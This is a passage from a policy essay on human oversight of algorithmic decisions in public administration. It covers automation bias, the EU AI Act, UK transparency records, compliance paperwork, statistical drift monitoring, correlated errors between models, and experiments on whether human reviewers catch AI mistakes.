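Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. But it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough. Providers also cannot control several causes of the bias, such as workload and tiredness, which depend on the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14's requirement of effective oversight should oblige providers to check whether their measures work, and that Article 26 plausibly gives deployers a similar duty for the causes they control.

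Enforcing either duty after the event would be hard. A regulator can't usually tell from one bad decision whether the reviewer trusted the machine too much or simply made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical approach for now is to have experts examine the time stamps and working conditions. They suggest that testing the whole oversight arrangement by experiment might be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to impose that burden on every high-risk system.

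Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. They would test directly whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure, rather than accept an institution's assurance that a person is involved. They would plant errors and track override rates, as EDPS also recommends, and also measure the average time per case and how often reviewers escalate cases. They would set failure thresholds in advance at which the institution must stop or withdraw the system.

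Kasneci and Kasneci present these indicators as illustrations that nobody has yet validated across settings. Handlers can easily satisfy some of them without making better decisions. For example, a handler can keep a file open for 48 minutes while doing something else, or catch every planted error by rejecting everything the software produces.

The benefits office could guard against this by comparing two groups of handlers. Suppose it takes 200 old claims that the software would have flagged, and has since established that 150 are honest and 50 contain real errors. One group judges the files with the flags and the software's reasons, and the other judges the same files without them. If the first group refuses 24 of the honest claims and the second refuses 12, the flags are probably misleading the handlers, although no single file could have shown this. The office must also count the real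 errors that each group misses, since a group that approved everything would never refuse an honest claim.

At 48 minutes a claim, one reading of all the files by each group takes 320 hours. That is as much time as the extra review measures estimated earlier would take in a month, but the office would spend it only once for each version of the software. The office would need to borrow handlers from elsewhere, because with four people it couldn't separate the effect of the flags from differences between individuals.

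### Predictions that review can't repair

Some critics would reject certain systems before testing any reviewer. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems as case studies. They argue that the same faults undermine the claimed accuracy, fairness and efficiency of all eight, and that developers can't easily fix these faults by changing the design.

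One fault is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A tool might correctly predict that a claimant will still be out of work in a year, but the office wouldn't know from this whether a training course would help. Developers also often predict what they can measure instead of what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. Social outcomes are hard to predict for any individual, however much data a developer has. The paper concludes that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful.

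A reviewer can do little about these faults. A handler who receives a prediction of long-term unemployment can't check it against the claimant's file, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The software that flags claims for investigation is different, because a handler with enough time and evidence can often find out whether a claim already contains an error. Wang and her co-authors' argument is therefore stronger against systems like the one that sorted unemployed people in Poland than against a tool that finds mismatched records.

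### Whether proof can come before use

One objection is that an institution can't know how oversight will work until it has used it. Volunteers in a trial have no backlog or manager counting closed cases, and they haven't yet learned to trust the system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Reviewers who pass a test in their first week might therefore fail it six months later.

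Green replies that agencies can gather evidence in stages, beginning with laboratory tests. For the benefits office, the comparison on old claims would be one stage. The office could also run the software on current claims for two months without showing handlers its flags. This would test the software without exposing anyone to it, but wouldn't show how handlers respond to flags. The office would need a small live pilot to see how they respond under normal pressure, with a full manual check of every refusal before it took effect. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model after a pilot of this general kind, so institutions can sometimes get useful evidence before full use.

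Early tests are better at ruling out a bad arrangement than at confirming a good one. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If they catch 54 of 60, the range is still about 80% to 95%. Rare failures may not appear in the sample. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure, which implies that approval should expire unless the institution repeats the test.

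Fairness is harder to test than accuracy because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. A reviewer might still reasonably find the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that threshold. A trial can't show whether the reviewer was right until someone decides which standard applies, and Green would leave such questions to the public review.

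### Whether human decisions should face the same test

The other objection is that nobody demands such proof of human decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A benefits handler who picks claims to investigate by instinct may be no better. If the rule requires proof only for new systems, it protects whatever the office already does, including its prejudices.

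Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm could instead hire more handlers or simplify the benefit rules, and that it should compare the algorithm with those reforms as well as with current practice. This is right in principle, but an office with no money for staff may do nothing, leaving its claimants with the old errors.

Scale is a stronger reason for the unequal treatment. One careless handler harms the people whose claims they process, while a badly set threshold affects every claimant at once, as in Michigan. Even so, the system should be judged against handlers working without the software. The trial on old claims already includes this comparison. If the handlers' decisions turn out worse, the office has evidence for adopting the system.

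Waiting for that evidence does harm if the software would have made fewer mistakes. Suppose handlers working by hand wrongly refuse 60 honest claimants a month, and the software with its reviewers would wrongly refuse 40. A six-month delay then means 120 more people are wrongly refused. But if the software with its reviewers would wrongly refuse 80, an office that starts at once adds 20 wrong refusals every month until somebody notices. After six months that also comes to 120 people, and an office that takes no random samples and doesn't count appeals separately for each system could easily take longer than that to notice.

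## The case that only outside pressure turns paper duties into practice

Even if the law demands proof before use, the office that wants the software will usually write that proof. Some researchers and campaigners see this as the central problem. They expect institutions to respond to a duty by producing documents, and to change their decisions only when someone outside can examine those decisions and penalise bad ones. Their argument draws on nearly fifty years of research on organisations, much of which explains how people acting in good faith end up producing paperwork without changing their decisions, so they don't have to assume that officials lie.

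### How organisations turn duties into documents

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan laid the foundation for this argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They concluded that organisations need to look legitimate as well as be efficient, and so keep many plans, departments and procedures that contribute little to daily work. A hospital without the expected committees looks negligent and may lose funding, so it sets them up. But the expected procedures often slow the work or conflict with one another, so the hospital keeps them separate from what staff actually do. It leaves the details to professionals, states its goals vaguely and avoids close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. In a benefits office run this way, nobody has much reason to check whether handlers follow the review policy.

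Michael Power, an accounting professor, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why sending in an auditor can disappoint. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling the work, and the organisation learns to produce records that they can check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The organisation may give the audit to a small unit that keeps the auditors away from everyone else. Or staff may start working mainly to satisfy the audit, as handlers would if they wrote longer reasons for each decision because the auditor counted the words.

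Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when such documents reach the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without saying exactly what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. They told employers that these would protect them in court, though this claim had little legal basis at first. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that courts increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up defining what it requires.

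Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws are often vague too, and Waldman argues that compliance staff and software vendors have turned them into checklists, training records and assessment forms that substitute for protecting people's data. Facebook's experience fits this account. Under a 2012 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company had to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned during the two years the report covered that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. PwC's report shows that an outside review is not enough if it examines the wrong thing.

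### From a legal standard to an unchanged decision

The same sequence could leave the AI Act's oversight duty existing only on paper. Suppose it is 2028 and Article 26 applies to the benefits office's software. The office's lawyers can't tell how much training or authority counts as "necessary" for its overseers, and no court has ruled on the question, so they ask what other offices do.

Other offices have bought a template from a consultancy. One of its questions is whether a human reviews the output, with a box for yes and a space for the reviewer's job title. The law was about whether the reviewer can change a wrong result, but the template only establishes that there is a reviewer. The template therefore leaves out most of the duty, although nobody decided to remove it.

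The team leader completes the template, the handlers take a forty-minute online course, and the head of service signs the form. The office has spent money and time on this, and the people involved sincerely believe they have complied. But the handlers still work through the same queue on the same screen, with the same number of claims to clear each week.

When a regulator then asks for evidence of oversight, the office sends the form and the course certificates, which look much like everyone else's because everyone bought the same template. A claimant who sues gets the same file. The judge can't easily decide whether a handler needs 20 minutes or 48, so the judge asks whether the office followed accepted practice, and finds that it did. The template then becomes, in effect, the legal standard, and an office that spends 320 extra hours a month on careful review gains no legal advantage over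 one that fills in the form.

This last step remains a prediction, and courts might read "effective" oversight more strictly than American judges read employment law.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK has already tried to make its public bodies more open about AI, with mixed results. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, and the government publishes the completed records online. The standard was voluntary when it appeared in November 2021, and the government made it mandatory for central departments on 6 February 2024.

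The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also covers arm's-length bodies (public agencies that operate at some distance from ministers) if they deal with the public. From the pilot stage onward, these bodies must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Scoring and triage count, so a British version of the benefits office's software would need a record. Bodies may leave out what they could withhold under freedom of information law, but the policy warns them not to apply the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly.

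The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, found only 33 records in January 2025, eleven months after the mandate. Only 18 of those came from central government, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). The committee said slow progress was putting public trust at risk and asked the responsible department to report on compliance within six months.

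The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records by May 2025. Officials had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months, which leaves about six from the standard's first two and a half years. The government then promised that, by the end of 2025, departments would publish records for every relevant tool they had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reported that they did so and counted 125 records in April 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated survey of the whole collection, found 136 records from 73 bodies. No body had more than six, not even the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of the country's benefits.

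Pressure therefore produced records, although the figures can't show whether Parliament's criticism, the deadline or control over budgets had the most effect. The ATRS is government policy, not law, as the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Its main sanction is financial, since a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a relevant tool. This gives officials a reason to comply, but it probably wouldn't cover a tool added free in a software update.

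It is much harder to say how many tools still lack a record. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the departments' records give "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. But the deadline excluded arm's-length bodies and any tool that departments hadn't identified by March 2025. Two months after the deadline, Murray said no single mechanism counted every AI tool in use. Without that total, 136 records could cover most of the relevant tools or a small fraction of them. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar weakness, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

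The records also rely on each body's account of itself. They must describe human oversight and risk assessments, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that they also explain the role of trained staff in decisions. But the scope policy doesn't provide for anyone to visit an office and compare the record with what those staff do. The government's March 2026 evaluation of the records examined whether they increased public understanding and trust, which a flattering record might do as well as an accurate one.

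Similarly, Australian federal agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but a year later many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### What the Open Rights Group would add

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, wants to replace much of this self-reporting with outside control. Its paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, makes eight proposals for a possible AI bill. Public bodies would assess each system's effect on human rights before using it, ideally in public to prevent box ticking. They would need authorisation for each use, and new authorisation before repurposing a system. Auditors would examine systems periodically, and bodies would have to report errors, perhaps through the ATRS.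 Under sunset clauses, approval for high-risk systems would lapse after a set period unless the body obtained it again.

Two further proposals would make public bodies less dependent on their suppliers, through contracts that let them replace parts of a system and through open-source alternatives. The last proposal would create an independent authority, accountable to Parliament, that could block systems and enforce audits.

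Sunset clauses would probably change behaviour most. At present the benefits office can keep its software running by doing nothing, and anyone who objects has to prove that the software is faulty. If approval lapsed every two years, the office would have to produce evidence or switch the software off. Each renewal could include the repeated tests of reviewers that Spatola recommends. But if the authority renewed approvals by reading forms, renewal would only add to the office's paperwork.

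The authority would need specialists to judge evidence properly, and the government already struggles to hire them. The Public Accounts Committee reports that about half the roles in civil service digital recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks for adequate resources but doesn't estimate the cost.

### Privacy officers with real influence

The strongest evidence against this view comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), which draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. American privacy law was patchy and vague, so the theory of paper compliance would predict written policies with little effect on practice. But these officers had access to senior executives, took part in decisions about new products, and treated privacy as a matter of meeting customers'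 expectations.

The officers thought vague law had helped them. Because nobody could say exactly what the FTC would punish next, their companies needed someone with judgment rather than a checklist. Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to four European countries in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and found that officers were most influential in the United States and Germany. Officers in France and Spain put more of their effort into meeting specific legal requirements. If the same applies to AI, a regulator that responds to paper compliance with longer and more precise rules could make the problem worse.

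Those who favour outside pressure reply that these companies already faced a good deal of it. The FTC could bring a case and impose twenty years of supervision, and state laws forced companies that lost customers' data to tell them. Bamberger and Mulligan themselves give both as reasons for the officers' influence. Their finding therefore concerns vague duties backed by an active and unpredictable regulator, and doesn't show that vague duties work on their own.

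The officers were also describing their own importance. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other staff who worked on technology products, and found that the privacy officers' ideas often hadn't reached the people designing the products. Both accounts may be accurate, since an officer can have influence with the chief executive but little contact with the engineers. Neither study measured what happened to customers' data.

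Even so, the example of the American and German officers suggests that outside pressure is not enough on its own. It has to reach someone inside who understands the system and has the authority to change it. If the benefits office employed such a person, they could use the prospect of an inspection to argue for more reviewers. Without such a person, the office would more likely give the inspector's letter to whoever keeps the forms.

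### Pressure on decisions instead of documents

If organisations respond to whatever outsiders check, outsiders should check decisions. An auditor of the benefits office would need access to the software, the logs and the claims, including any that the supplier holds, and should choose the sample without the office's help. With the legal power to do so, the auditor could also ask a claimant's doctor or former employer for facts missing from the file, which would expose errors in the file itself. Someone other than the office should choose the auditor, since a firm that depends on the office for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

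Penalties work only if the office expects to be caught. The extra 320 hours of review a month come to 3,840 hours a year, or about €154,000 at an assumed €40 an hour. If the office has a one in fifty chance each year of an inspection exposing its reviews as a sham, the fine must exceed about €7.7 million before cheating costs more than complying. With a one in five chance, the fine need only exceed about €770,000. More frequent inspections can therefore make much smaller fines an effective deterrent.

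The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for deployers who breach Article 26. But it lets member states decide how far to fine public authorities, and a fine on a benefits office mostly moves money from one public account to another. An order to stop using the software would probably worry the office's managers more than a fine would.

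Lawsuits can force a change even before a judgment. In August 2020 the UK's Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged it in court. Few individual applicants could have brought that case, because they didn't know how the tool had rated them. For this reason, Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that the state shouldn't rely mainly on complaints and appeals by the people whom AI harms. Rights to sue would therefore help more if charities and unions could use them on behalf of a group. Edelman's research suggests that judges would also need to ask whether a review procedure catches errors before they accept it as a defence. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and request an explanation of some decisions, but doesn't itself create a right to compensation.

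Publishing results would give all these outsiders something to act on. The benefits office could usefully publish the error rates from its monitoring and the share of refusals overturned on appeal. The ATRS could carry these figures beside each tool's description. Managers would have some reason to improve the numbers without improving the decisions, for instance by making appeals harder to lodge. They would have less control over an error rate that the outside auditor calculated from claims the auditor had picked.

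## The case for fewer duties and more automated monitoring

The remedies so far would all give the benefits office more to do, from 320 extra hours of review a month to trials, renewals and audits. Some officials and researchers expect extra duties to make matters worse, because skilled staff are scarce and every duty takes some of their time. On this view, the law should impose few duties, aim them at the most serious uses and let software do as much of the checking as possible. Fewer duties and automated monitoring often have different supporters. Those who want fewer duties mostly object to paperwork, while one of the bluntest calls for automated monitoring came from an official whose department could no longer afford the reviewers.

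### Why governments have cut back the duties

Vought writes in M-25-21 that American agencies' policies on AI risk should contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, and that effort should be proportionate to the risk. He says officials at the lowest appropriate level should be able to accept that risk so that the agency can act quickly. Agencies should also reuse one another's performance assessments, approve closely related uses together and invest in technical tools that make compliance cheaper.

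Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House (2025) announcement that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation outside government, also found that agencies could struggle to navigate AI guidance layered on top of procurement rules, and that they had particular trouble working out when to do risk assessments.

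Even so, the memorandum ends with a table of ten actions for agencies, including a compliance plan, a policy on generative AI and, for the larger ones, a governance board. It also gives each agency's chief AI officer roles that can conflict. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates", but they also oversee the safeguards and can waive them.

In Europe the argument is more about timing. The European Union's legislators wrote that delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that has to comply before the standards exist must guess what they will require, and may have to do the work twice. The legislators also dropped a compulsory template for monitoring products after sale, so that providers can design their own plans. The Commission must publish a voluntary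 template by September 2027.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind these changes, estimated possible savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did no impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. It therefore had no estimate of the harm a longer wait would do to people whom high-risk systems are used to assess in the meantime.

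The EU example offers only limited support for having fewer duties. Legislators postponed Articles 14 and 26 but left their core requirements in place. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had classified as exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council kept registration and shortened the form.

### How procedure uses up skill

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, gives a more general explanation of why reasonable rules turn out badly. Her example is FISMA, the federal information security law, which offers about 300 security controls. A competent team should choose the ones that suit its software, but she writes that teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch.

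This happens because people at several levels must sign off the launch, and most of them can't judge which controls matter. If something goes wrong, nobody will blame them for demanding too many controls. Each of them therefore chooses the safest reading of the rule, and the discretion that lawmakers intended is gone by the time the rule reaches the team. The team spends months on irrelevant controls and has less time for testing, so the software is less secure.

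A duty to oversee AI could go the same way. The law might require the benefits office to provide suitable oversight, the ministry might turn that into 40 questions, and the regional office might insist on a written answer to each. The one analyst who understands the flagging software would spend the week answering them. Pahlka thinks government already has too many people watching and too few doing. When she worked on California's unemployment insurance crisis in 2020, only a handful of the department's 5,000 staff understood any part of its IT systems, and nobody understood how all the parts fitted together.

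Legal researcher Nicholas Caputo finds a similar pattern over a longer period in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Caputo argues that American law has long tried to keep expert agencies accountable by requiring them to keep records and give reasons. These requirements have kept agencies within the law, but they have also accumulated and made government harder to understand and less effective.

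Pahlka's evidence consists mostly of cases she has seen or heard about, and it doesn't show how often good safeguards turn into obstacles. She also writes that government needs constraints on AI, and that loosening them too far would be neither practical nor desirable. She mainly wants competent staff, and removing a form doesn't by itself provide them. If the analyst's week is freed up and the office then cuts the analyst's post, oversight will be weaker than before.

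### When there is nobody to put in the loop

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference on 21 October 2026 that the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

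Rojas said AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected buffer zone. The agency should then monitor the networks and tools continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

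Rojas was talking about computer security, where a wrong action may lock an account or block a connection. His remark is good evidence of a staff shortage, but it doesn't show that monitoring can replace a person who decides about sickness benefit. One of his conditions, minimal privileges, does suit the benefits office well. Its software might be allowed to pay a claim or pass it to a handler, but never to refuse one.

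### What software can watch

Input checks are the simplest kind of monitoring. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, includes checks for stale or missing data, changed units and unexpected categories. The benefits office could run the same checks on its claims. If an employer started sending monthly earnings when the software was set up for weekly ones, its workers would appear to earn about four times as much. A check on average earnings could catch this on the first day, before the office refused anyone.

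Input checks work before anyone knows whether the decisions were right, but they can't establish whether the software is still accurate. They can detect a change in the data, which may or may not have made the software less accurate. Accuracy can also fall without any change in the data. If parliament changes who qualifies for sickness benefit, for example, the claims may look exactly as they did before while the right answers are different.

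To find that kind of fault, the office has to compare the software's output with what turned out to be true, ideally for each group of claimants. *FairMon* (2026), a monitoring tool, does this in an example about scores that predict reoffending. Among people who did reoffend, it calculates what share of each group had scored above six, and raises an alert if the highest and lowest shares differ by more than ten percentage points. The benefits office could calculate how many honest claimants in each group it had flagged. For this it would need its random sample of unflagged claims, because otherwise it would know the truth only about people it had investigated. It should also allow for slow appeals, since a wrong refusal can look sound until the claimant has had time to overturn it.

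The office also needs to know who belongs to which group. Pahlka cites a review in which 21 of 25 federal agencies reported serious data problems when they tried to assess equity, largely because of earlier laws on privacy and paperwork. The EU has made this somewhat easier. Since July 2026, deployers as well as providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, though legislators kept a strict necessity test that the Commission had wanted to relax, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

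Measuring a gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reviews research in which apparent bias came from the market around an algorithm, and cites work tracing disparities in credit scores to poorer data on minority and low-income borrowers. If one large employer kept bad records, the software would flag its former workers more often, and retraining it might not help them.

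### Where to set the alarm

When groups are small, their error rates can differ by chance. Suppose the office compares two groups of 100 claimants each month, and the software wrongly flags 25% of both in the long run. The monthly rates will still differ by about ten points or more in roughly one month in ten. An office that tracked 20 such comparisons would have about two false alarms to investigate every month.

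Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small deviations until they are too large to ignore. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical risk models, uses this rule:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

Here S_t is the gap between two groups in the latest batch of patients, μ₀ is the normal gap and κ is a small allowance for noise, set at 0.005. The total C_t can't fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a limit of at least 0.15. If the gap widens from its normal 0.04 to 0.06, each batch adds 0.015 and the alarm sounds after ten batches. If the gap jumps to 0.12, each batch adds 0.075 and the alarm sounds after two.

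KAISEN calculates each gap over 1,200 patients. The benefits office flags 600 claims a month, so it would need two months to fill each separate batch of 1,200. It would wait twenty months to learn of the smaller change and four months to learn of the larger one. A national agency that flags 60,000 claims a month could learn of both within a week. Automated monitoring therefore suits large agencies better than small offices, unless the small offices pool their figures.

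The tests of these alarms used artificial faults. KAISEN's designers lowered the scores of disadvantaged patients step by step and checked whether the alarm noticed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated drift and reports that no drift was observed in a system in use. Such tests show that an alarm can detect a change its designers anticipated.

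### Asking a second model

These statistics don't identify which claims the software got wrong. To find those, the office could send doubtful claims to people. If the software estimates the probability that a claim contains an error, the office might pay claims below 10% and give the rest to handlers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on managing AI programmers, recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome, which for the benefits office means before it stops a payment. But sending only doubtful claims to handlers misses errors in claims the software rates as safe. If an earnings record is false, for example, the software may get the claim wrong and still give it a low probability of error.

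A second model that reads the same file might disagree with the first and so expose the mistake. How often it does so depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both are wrong together is:

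p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the office's software wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest claims, and a second model would wrongly flag 50. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only five claims, so the second model exposes 95 of the 100 wrong flags. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 25 claims, and the second model exposes 75. In the worst case, both are wrong on the same 50 claims, and the second model exposes only 50.

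Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on simple true-or-false statements. When they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors, in one comparison from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. An office that buys its second model from a different company may therefore gain little, and would often do better to choose the more accurate model.

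*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using a different type of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised grading models it tested.

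Supporters of automated checking reply that the office can ask each model two opposite questions, such as whether the claimant earned more than the limit and whether the claimant earned no more than the limit. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the office can tell this without knowing the claimant's earnings. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. However, the check misses models that are consistently wrong, and a well-trained model rarely contradicts itself.

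For benefits, at least, it is better to give the second model different evidence. Two models that read the same false earnings record are likely to reach the same false conclusion. With access to recent tax data, even an ordinary and rather old model could detect the error. The office should also keep a set of claims with known answers for testing the second model, because an update from the supplier can change its judgments.

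### Results from working systems

Few institutions have published measured results from automated monitoring of decisions about people. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. They found agreement that institutions should monitor AI after launch, but few established methods for doing so. Experts found drift hard to detect and had not settled how much monitoring to leave to software.

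The most encouraging example is software that checks people. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a language model to read clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of likely mistakes. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician made the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped write the study. Penda also coached its clinicians in using the warnings, so the result doesn't show what would happen in an agency that installed alerts because it had no staff.

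The closest example in public administration is *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of past records from a partly automated recruitment system at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The system treated groups about equally overall, but there were large disparities at particular stages, in particular sectors and for particular groups, and they changed over time. Monitoring only the overall figure would have missed these disparities. A monitor that covered each stage might have detected them much earlier than the audit did, but only if someone had included the steps carried out by people.

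### Who answers the alerts

Someone in the benefits office still has to decide what to measure, investigate alerts and correct the decisions behind them. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of hiring staff with AI skills among the obstacles to monitoring. This shortage makes automation attractive, but automation doesn't remove it. Pahlka's warning also applies, because if the law prescribed 300 statistics for every system, the analyst would spend the week explaining harmless alerts.

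Supporters can reply that monitoring needs far fewer people than careful review of every case. Suppose a second check, using tax data, lets the office pay 300 of its 600 flagged claims automatically, and handlers review the rest. Each month, the office spends 40 hours reading a random sample of 50 automatically paid claims and 20 hours on two false alarms. Without hiring anyone, it still has 420 of its 480 hours for the other 300 claims. That is 84 minutes each, slightly more than the 80 minutes that the full package of review measures would take.

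The calculation holds only if the second check reliably identifies sound claims. One in four flagged claims contains a real error, so a useless check would leave errors in about 12 of the 50 sampled claims, while a good one might leave two or three. The office would know within a month or two whether the check was working. Until then, most of the mistakes would be payments it shouldn't have made, which cost public money and which claimants may later have to repay. Nobody would go without sickness benefit because a machine refused it.

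## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch a good share of the errors without overriding many correct outputs. Researchers have measured how well bankers, recruiters, doctors and child welfare staff do this. Some of these groups corrected the system fairly well, but in others wrong suggestions misled even very experienced people.

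### Bankers and recruiters

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research service ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The team first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The applicants also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The professionals then acted as employers, who earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums, or as lenders, who earned more if the applicant had repaid more.

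Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used all six facts and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The remaining 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The team told participants which AI they were using, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

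Participants mostly ignored both AIs. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. This cost them money, because their own choices did no better than picking at random. Lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 units per loan, and would have got 120 by following its grades. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so these figures may overstate the AI's advantage.

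The grades still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

Its effect on gender bias is less certain. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. But the detailed analysis in the full report finds that the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence, and that the switch to favouring men appeared mainly among male participants.

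The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they did not see automation bias. Algorithm aversion is hardly better for oversight, since participants ignored much of the useful advice and still accepted some of the discriminatory advice. Their own preferences also influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

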